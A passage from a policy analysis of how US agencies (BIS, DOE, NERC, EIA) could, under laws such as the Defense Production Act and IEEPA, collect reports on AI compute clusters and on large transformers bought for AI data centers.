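BIS was also unsure how many companies the rule would affect. Its estimates ran from 25 to 1,837, with annualized costs between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The upper estimate counted every telecommunications reseller in the country, because BIS didn't know which of them resold cloud services. Violators could have faced civil or criminal penalties under IEEPA.

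BIS summarized objections from the 21 comments it received in 2021. Some commenters thought skilled hackers would get around any identity check. Others expected high costs or predicted that foreign customers would switch to foreign cloud companies. BIS dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, which it had decided was too burdensome. It also accepted the argument that the 2021 order didn't apply to American companies' overseas subsidiaries. This left a significant gap for AI, because a foreign developer might have avoided being reported by renting from such a subsidiary. The commenters couldn't have raised that point, since they wrote two years before Biden added AI to the rule.

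The emergency power itself created a bigger gap. If a Korean company and an American company had trained identical models on the same computers, the cloud provider would have reported only the Korean company.

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked EO 14110, which had ordered the collection of reports on AI training. The older order on customer identity, EO 13984, remained in force. Trump's March 2026 notice renewing the cyber emergency still lists it among the steps taken under that emergency. Commerce could therefore finalize the identity checks without the AI reports. But as of March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still described the rule as proposed, and there has been no sign of a final version since.

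### The survey of AI developers

EO 14110 also required Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to collect information from two groups. Companies developing very powerful models would report on their training, their security and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would report its existence, location and total computing power.

Commerce could already do this under section 705, the survey power it had used on transformer makers in 2020. On January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS later wrote in the Federal Register that it had collected information this way, so at least some companies answered. It didn't publish the answers or say how many companies had replied.

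In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace this single survey with quarterly reports. An American company would have to notify BIS if it was doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual additions or multiplications)
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, with its machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second

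An H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. The cluster threshold was therefore about 100,000 H100s, which draw about 130 MW by the estimate used earlier, less than half of what one 300 MVA transformer can carry. The proposal didn't specify a precision, and at 8-bit precision the chip is twice as fast, so 50,000 would be enough. A cluster exactly at the threshold would need a million seconds, or just under 12 days, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations at full theoretical speed, and longer in practice.

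BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, compared with ten hours for the 2020 transformer survey. The number of companies would have grown quickly if BIS had left the thresholds unchanged. At the rate of efficiency gains given earlier, chips three years newer than the H100 could reach the cluster threshold with about 32 MW.

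### What BIS would have learned

A company would first have notified BIS in a short email, due on the 15th of January, April, July or October. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

The questions had to cover:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from sabotage or theft
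- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), and how they were protected
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous
- anything else about safety, reliability or risks to national security

Biden's order required cluster owners to report locations, but none of these topics explicitly covers location. BIS could still have asked about it, because the list was a minimum. It could presumably have asked about a site's power supply too, but nothing in the proposal suggests that it planned to.

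The proposal would have covered some sites that import checks miss. It would have applied to American companies and their foreign branches, and as written it didn't require the cluster to be in the United States. The American owner of the Persian Gulf campus in the earlier example might therefore have had to report it.

The reports would have come fairly late, however. A developer had to disclose plans only six months ahead. Large transformers have such long lead times that orders for them could have revealed a site more than a year before the first notice was due.

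### Is an AI safety report a defense-industry survey?

The Defense Production Act allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS presented the quarterly rule as such a study in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). In the Federal Register, it pointed to products that already use AI, including piloting software, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity tools. BIS argued that if the armed forces are going to depend on AI models, the government needs to know who can build them and whether they are reliable and hard to sabotage. BIS said the government also needs to prepare for enemies who use similar models to develop weapons.

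The obvious legal objection is that this reasoning has no clear limit. Almost every important technology has some military use, so the same argument could justify permanent reporting by makers of cars or medicines. A court might also have doubted that the results of a test for biological-weapons risk help much in assessing industrial capacity. Biden's order was mainly about making AI safe, so the defense argument looks a little like an afterthought.

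The government had decent answers. The act allows it to "require such reports and the keeping of such records", and that language isn't limited to a single survey. And a model that fails safety tests may be useless to the armed forces, just as an unreliable engine would be.

The objection is much stronger against the safety questions than against the cluster reports, which cover who owns large computing clusters, where they are and how powerful they are. Collecting that information is close to asking who can make large transformers. No court appears to have ruled on the objection before Trump revoked the order.

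AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* listed the quarterly rule as unfinished in November 2024, and the rule apparently never became final. Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect the reports but didn't change section 705. As long as Congress keeps that section in force, Commerce can send AI companies another survey.

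### Reporting rules for AI data centers in 2025

Six days before he left office, Biden signed another order that came closer to connecting AI with transformers. The White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025) defined an AI data center as one used primarily to develop or operate AI. It gave the Energy Department 60 days to publish draft reporting requirements for these data centers, covering each stage from mining the materials to scrapping the equipment.

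The reports would have covered water, waste heat and the greenhouse gases released in making a site's components. Calculating the emissions from making a site's steel and copper requires some list of the equipment, so the reports might incidentally have included transformers. The deadline was in March 2025, after Trump had taken office, and DOE doesn't appear to have published a draft.

The same order told DOE to publish yearly forecasts of transformer supply and demand, with separate scenarios for growth in AI. DOE would also bring data center developers together with transformer makers, and could buy and resell transformers. These measures would have improved the national totals without showing who was buying each transformer.

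Biden also wanted to lease federal land for AI data centers. Applicants would have had to describe the site, the construction schedule and the AI training planned there, and the winners would have reported their investors. These disclosures would have provided several of the details needed for an end-use record, but only for companies that wanted federal land.

Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, when he signed his own order to speed up permits, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The White House objected to the diversity and climate requirements in Biden's order in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which didn't mention transformers. Trump's order offers loans, grants and tax incentives to data centers that add more than 100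 MW of demand. Companies that apply will presumably have to describe their projects, but those that don't need the money can withhold this information.

### Energy surveys

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the Energy Department, began three pilot surveys of data centers in March 2026. The agency's *EIA launches pilot survey on energy use at data centers* (2026) describes online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state, and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data center. The questions cover energy sources, electricity use, the site and its servers. The Institute for Energy Research says they also cover cooling systems and measures of efficiency.

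On the day EIA announced the pilots, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley sent it a letter calling for mandatory annual reports from data centers and other large users (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). The Department of Energy (2026) replied on April 9 that the paperwork clearance for the pilots required the answers to be voluntary. A week later, Warren's office announced in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) that the senators had secured mandatory reporting. This was premature, because EIA had only said that it planned a mandatory survey. The pilots were due to end in September, and the mandatory survey doesn't appear to have started by early December.

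EIA has a firmer legal basis than BIS had. A 1974 law lets it demand information from major energy consumers without an emergency or a national-defense justification. But it still has to follow the rules for approving government surveys. In early 2024 it used an emergency clearance to make cryptocurrency miners report their electricity use. The miners sued, and within weeks EIA dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

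### Why so little data came in

| Measure | Legal basis | Who reports | Any data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-customer rule | IEEPA and the 2015 cyber emergency | Cloud companies, about foreign customers | No; never final |
| January 2024 AI survey | Defense Production Act | Developers chosen by BIS | Yes, unpublished |
| Quarterly AI reports | Defense Production Act | Developers and cluster owners | No; never final |
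| Data center reports under EO 14141 | Executive order | AI data centers | Apparently none |
| EIA pilots | EIA's statistical powers | Companies that agree to answer | No results published yet |

BIS sent out its survey in less than three months because it already had a program for questioning companies about their industries. The cloud rule needed new duties, definitions and penalties, and Commerce took three years just to propose it.

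The slower measures were also easier to cancel. If Commerce had finished the two rules by the end of 2024, the next administration would normally have needed another rulemaking to repeal them. Because they were still proposals, Trump could remove their basis with one signature. The emergency behind the cloud rule was renewed, whereas the 2020 grid emergency had lapsed, but the renewal didn't preserve the AI reports.

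Surveys can also miss undeclared sites. BIS and EIA both started with companies they had already identified, whereas the quarterly rule would have required any company above the thresholds to report, including companies BIS had never heard of.

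## How could these channels be made to record equipment bought for AI?

DOE could ask about AI on its license applications, or require sales reports from the manufacturers it approves, without changing the law. Neither step would reliably cover a transformer that one American company makes and sells to another. NERC could ask about such a transformer once data center owners are registered, but only a new statute would clearly let the government make every buyer report who will use the power. The emergency law used for EO 14421 includes a broad power to demand records, which the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling against tariffs left in place. But DOE can use that power only to deal with the foreign threat that Trump declared.

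A single order shows how five possible designs differ. Suppose that in March 2027 the developer of the 1,000 MW campus orders a 300 MVA transformer from a factory in South Korea. The buyer named in the contract is a project company that the developer set up for this site. An AI company leases the computers in early 2028, the transformer arrives that autumn, and the substation first carries power in spring 2029. Any report filed at purchase would need updating, because in March 2027 even the developer doesn't know who the final user will be.

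### Questions on the license form

EO 14421 lets DOE license purchases that it would otherwise prohibit. In its September request for information, DOE asked what a license application should contain, according to McGuireWoods. DOE could therefore include all seven fields of the end-use record on the application form. The buyer would fill in the form and DOE would keep it.

The developer would normally need no license for the Korean transformer, so it would not have to fill out the form. But if the transformer's cooling controller came from a Chinese company, and DOE had found that such controllers pose an undue risk, the developer would have to apply before buying. It could give the rating, maker, buyer, site and purpose in the application. DOE could collect the other two fields through license conditions that require the developer to name its tenant within 30 days of signing the lease and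 report the day the substation first carried power.

These records would be detailed, because a buyer who needs DOE's permission has a good reason to answer fully. But there would be few of them, since by the middle estimate DOE could act on only about 8% of the large transformers bought for AI. DOE might also license a whole class of purchases, as the Treasury often does in sanctions programs, and buyers in that class would then not have to apply.

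### Sales reports from approved manufacturers

The order lets the Energy Secretary set the criteria for prequalifying vendors. He could require each prequalified vendor to tell DOE every three months which large transformers it had sold in the United States.

The Korean manufacturer's report for spring 2027 would give the transformer's rating and maker, the project company, and the delivery address. A later report might include the date the transformer was first powered, because manufacturers often help put large transformers into service. The manufacturer would have no reason to know about the AI company.

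DOE would have a sound security reason to ask for these reports. If someone found a flaw in a controller that DOE had approved, DOE could use the sales records to identify which substations to warn. Manufacturers could write the reports fairly easily, since they know who paid for each transformer.

The weakness is that joining the approved-vendor list is voluntary. A South Korean manufacturer could sell without DOE's approval because South Korea isn't on the arms list, although its customers' lenders might prefer an approved vendor. If customers disliked the reports, some manufacturers would probably stay off the approved-vendor list.

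### An inventory of each site

DOE could instead require a campus's owner to list, on demand, everything in its substation. The list could give each transformer's rating, maker, owner, site and the date it was first energized, and DOE could also ask about the purpose and the tenant. The list would also include secondhand transformers and those from canceled projects, which a record of new sales might miss.

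The order gives DOE some of what it needs for this. The Secretary can make owners identify installed equipment, and Pillsbury notes that the order doesn't automatically exclude systems on the customer's side of the meter. But the Secretary must first find that the equipment has a foreign tie and poses a risk, and he may need the owners' information to make that finding. He might avoid this problem by making findings about a class of equipment, such as one model of Chinese controller.

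The cutoff date is a bigger obstacle. The power covers only equipment from before August 26, 2026, so the inventory would omit the transformer ordered in March 2027 even if it came from China. Trump could move the date with another order. DOE could also rely on IEEPA's general power to demand records, which has no such cutoff.

### A NERC data request

NERC could send an alert with questions, as it did in July 2020. It could also make a standing data request, which its rules allow for information it needs in its reliability work. NERC publishes a draft of the request for comment, and its board approves the final version. It already collects records of transformer outages on the transmission system this way.

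If FERC approves the registration of large computing sites in 2027, the campus's owner would have to register, because the campus is far above the proposed 50 MW threshold. NERC could then send the owner a yearly request about its transformers. Until the owner registered, NERC would have to ask the utility. The answers could include each transformer's rating, maker, owner, site and purpose, and when it was first energized. NERC would hold the answers under its confidentiality rules, and DOE wouldn't automatically see them.

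NERC's request could cover transformers from any country, including the United States, because its authority comes from the Federal Power Act, which doesn't require a foreign interest. Because that authority concerns reliability, NERC can justify asking whether a site trains AI, since training makes power demand swing, but it would struggle to justify asking for the tenant's name.

Federal paperwork rules could slow down a new data collection if FERC had to approve it. In early 2026, FERC had to seek public comment just to extend the paperwork for existing cybersecurity standards.

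### A law that makes buyers report

Congress could require anyone who buys a large transformer for use in the United States to report the purchase. Texas already has a similar requirement for companies registered with ERCOT, but it covers only networked equipment tied to four countries. A federal version could apply regardless of country and require the information missing from ERCOT's form.

The project company would report the order in April 2027 if the law were already in force and allowed 30 days for reporting. It would file an update when the AI company signed its lease and another when the substation first carried power. If the developer sold the transformer or sent it to another campus, it would have to report that too. Congress could also make manufacturers file a short notice of each sale, so officials could spot a buyer who had filed nothing.

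A threshold of 60 MVA per transformer would miss a campus that runs on hundreds of small gas engines. Congress could instead apply the duty once a buyer had ordered a total of, say, 100 MVA of transformers, of any size, for one site.

| Design | Who reports | Trigger | Fields it could fill | Who holds the data | Change in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License form | Buyer | A purchase DOE would otherwise prohibit | All seven, with follow-up reports | DOE | None; a DOE rule |
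| Sales reports | Approved vendor | A sale | Rating, maker, buyer, site; perhaps first power | DOE | None; a DOE rule |
| Site inventory | Site owner | DOE's demand | All except final user and purpose, unless DOE adds them | DOE | A new order, to cover recent purchases fully |
| NERC request | Registered owner or utility | NERC's request | All except final user | NERC | FERC approval, to register campus owners |
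| New statute | Buyer | A purchase for a site above the threshold | All seven | An agency Congress chooses | An act of Congress |

Sales reports and the NERC request would work well together. The reports would give officials the maker, buyer and site early, and the request would later add the purpose and date of first power. The two could fill every field except the final user, without a new statute. However, DOE and NERC would have to agree to share confidential files, and vendors that stayed off DOE's list would leave gaps in the records.

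### What IEEPA lets DOE demand

License applicants and approved vendors would answer DOE's questions because they wanted something from it. To compel answers from anyone else under the order, DOE would rely on IEEPA. The text of the law in govinfo's *Presidential authorities* shows that the President can require any person to keep full records, provide information under oath before, during or after a transaction, and hand over contracts, letters and account books. Trump delegated these powers to the Energy Secretary to carry out EO 14421.

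A violator faces a civil penalty of up to $250,000 (before adjustments for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $10 million transformer, the penalty could reach $20 million.

The information generally has to concern a transaction that IEEPA covers or property in which a foreign country or citizen "has or has had any interest". Because past interests count, DOE can ask about more transformers than it can ban. For example, once the developer has paid for its Korean transformer, DOE might be unable to order its removal but could still ask where the transformer is and what it powers.

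The purpose of the questions matters too. IEEPA lets the President use its powers only against a declared threat that comes mostly from abroad. It forbids using them "for any other purpose" and requires a new declaration for a new threat. The threat in EO 14421 is the foreign supply of grid equipment.

DOE could plausibly say that it needs to know what a transformer powers to judge the harm if it failed. Trump made much the same point when he wrote that AI had raised the stakes of an attack. DOE would find it harder to justify asking on a form how many chips the tenant had or which models it was training.

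A court might also object if officials used the form mainly to watch AI companies. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court effectively kept a citizenship question off the census because the government's stated reason appeared contrived. DOE could defend the form much more easily if its own grid-security staff used the answers.

Trump could declare a separate emergency about AI, but he would have to identify a threat that came mostly from abroad. A Chinese company renting American computers would fit that requirement better than an American company building its own campus.

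### What the tariff ruling changed

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the most important recent decision on IEEPA, six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the law doesn't let the President impose tariffs. The government had relied on his power to "regulate" importation. The majority answered that regulating doesn't normally include taxing, and that Congress grants the two powers separately.

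This reasoning doesn't undermine the power to demand records, because Congress granted that power explicitly. IEEPA also lists "investigate" among the powers it grants.

The ruling would be more of a problem for a register of every transformer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the majority saw IEEPA's listed powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A developer who buys a transformer from an American factory usually isn't engaged in foreign commerce, unlike one who imports a transformer from Korea.

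Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of extraordinary economic or political significance. They refused to make an exception for emergency laws. This part of the opinion isn't binding, because the other three justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary.

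Even if a majority adopted it, a modest reporting rule would probably survive. At the 2023 rate, Americans buy about 1,200 large transformers a year, assuming an average of 150 MVA each. If reporting each one took ten hours, like Commerce's 2020 survey, the reports would take about 12,000 hours a year nationwide. By contrast, the government had told the Court that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. A court might be more suspicious if DOE used the reports to decide which AI projects could go ahead.

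### Could DOE ask about an American-made transformer?

If the developer instead buys its transformer from a factory in the United States, the purchase normally falls outside EO 14421's ban. Whether DOE could still demand information under IEEPA depends on who owns the factory, what is in the transformer and who services it.

If a Korean company owns the factory, as Hyosung does in Memphis, it has at least an indirect interest in what the factory sells. DOE could argue that this interest is enough under IEEPA, and courts have generally read "any interest" broadly. But DOE would also have to explain how the information helped it carry out an order about foreign-produced equipment. Trump could make that easier by amending the order.

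An American-owned factory might well build a transformer with an imported core. DOE could ask about the core because a foreigner once owned it, but that past ownership would be a weak basis for asking about the AI company the transformer powers.

Remote access to equipment may give DOE another basis for investigating it. Pillsbury points out that a product assembled in the United States may still raise concerns because of its firmware, updates or maintenance. If a Chinese company had a contract to service the controls, DOE would have a foreign interest to investigate, but the customer could remove that interest by changing contractors.

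IEEPA doesn't plausibly cover a transformer that Americans build from American parts, sell to an American company and maintain. Commerce could still ask the manufacturer about its customers in a compulsory survey under the Defense Production Act, which doesn't require a foreign interest, if it could connect the questions to national defense. NERC could ask a registered owner. A lasting requirement for every buyer to report its purchases would need an act of Congress.

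### A definition that already exists

A reporting rule would have to say which sites count as AI sites. EO 14318, the order on faster permits that Trump signed in July 2025, already defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation" (Federal Register, 2025). By the earlier estimate, 100 MW is enough for about 77,000 H100s.

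The order also defines "Covered Components" as the materials, products and infrastructure that such projects need, including substations, transformers, switchgear and gas turbines. It sets no minimum size or voltage for transformers and covers them regardless of origin. The developer's transformer would count whether it came from South Korea or Ohio, and so would the hundreds of small ones inside the campus.

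Trump wrote the order, including this definition, to speed up construction by "easing Federal regulatory burdens". A developer who wants a faster permit will readily say that its AI load exceeds 100 MW. If the same threshold triggered a reporting duty, the developer would have a reason to stay below it. It might build two 95 MW phases through separate companies, or say that part of the load was for ordinary cloud computing.

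A reporting rule would have to count related phases of a project together and say how to count a site with several uses. NERC's broader test, which covers any site that mainly houses computing, would give developers fewer grounds to dispute whether the rule covers their site.

### Is DOE the right agency?

According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026), the department is consulting utilities, states and equipment manufacturers about the new rules. It has also asked for suggestions on data standards and pilot programs. Companies are already organizing their records, and Pillsbury advises clients to obtain records by serial number and inventory installed equipment. Adding a few fields to identify equipment bought for AI would therefore take little extra work.

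The Department of Energy (DOE) has asked for some of this information before. Its request for information, *Accelerating Speed to Power/Winning the Artificial Intelligence Race*, which had a November 2025 deadline, sought projects that could support at least 3,000 MW of new demand. DOE asked for each project's location, timeline and likely clients, and for the size and characteristics of the load. Responses were voluntary, and DOE said it would use them for planning without attributing them to anyone.

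DOE's staff are a weaker argument for using these channels than its contacts are. Pillsbury expects DOE to need the full 120 days to write its rules because of "staffing constraints". About 1,200 short reports a year shouldn't overwhelm a federal department, but checking them would require people who understand both transformers and data centers.

Grid security is also a poor fit for AI monitoring because its officials mainly care who made a transformer. They need to warn owners and judge the effects of a failure, so they have good reason to ask about the site and the type of load, but much less reason to ask for the tenant's name.

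DOE's other job is to get power to AI companies quickly. Its *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request for Information* offers 16 DOE sites for rapid data center construction. DOE also asked FERC to consider changing how very large users connect to the grid, as FERC's *Notice Extending Comment Period for Proposed ANOPR* describes. A department under pressure to speed up these projects might not look very hard for missing reports. Congress faced a similar conflict in nuclear power, and in 1974 it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry.

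DOE does hear about projects early, because developers already come to it for help. It could test the form at its own 16 sites, where it could make reporting a condition of the lease. A different agency could then check the reports.

Developers would worry about delay. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* think complying with the 2026 order could make projects slower and more expensive, even without questions about AI. Phillips and colleagues warn that a developer might have to change suppliers after placing an order, which could delay power to the site. The 2020 order caused "crippling uncertainty" about buying components, according to POWER.

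But that uncertainty came from a possible ban, whereas a company that only has to file a notice can go ahead with its purchase. Texas buyers have 180 days to report. Of the five designs, only the license form would make a buyer wait for an answer, and that buyer would need a license anyway.

Utilities might trust DOE less if it passed their information to officials who monitor AI, and they could respond by sharing less about threats, since much of that reporting is voluntary. DOE could reduce this risk by requiring data center developers to report equipment purchases and keeping those reports separate from what utilities volunteer. Utilities might even welcome the reports if they could see the ones for their own area, because a developer who has paid for five large transformers is probably serious about building there.

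The most serious objection to relying on EO 14421 is that it depends on the President. The 2020 order lasted less than nine months before Biden suspended it, and the new emergency will end in August 2027 unless Trump renews it. But emergencies of this kind often last nearly a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, and 39 of the 69 that presidents had declared by January 2024 were still in force.

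That record suggests the emergency would last, but the questions on AI might not. A later Energy Secretary could remove those questions from a form without changing the rest of the program, much as Trump dropped Biden's AI reports but kept the cyber emergency.

### Prospects in the next Congress

A statute would be harder to undo but also hard to pass. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Trump will be president until January 2029, so a bill would need either his signature or two-thirds of both houses. He has promised data center developers fewer federal burdens and would probably oppose a bill that its sponsors presented as a register of AI sites.

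A bill about electricity would have a better chance. Warren, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, already want data centers to report their energy use every year. Congress could add questions about transformers to that report and assign it to the Energy Information Administration, which has experience with compulsory surveys and no duty to approve or speed up projects. Supporters could argue that the answers would help utilities plan and show where the transformer shortage is worst. They might attach the measure to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

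If the bill became law in December 2027 and the agency took a year to write the rules, the first reports would be due around the end of 2028, when the transformer ordered in March 2027 would already be at the campus. To include it, Congress would also have to ask for past purchases, as Texas did.
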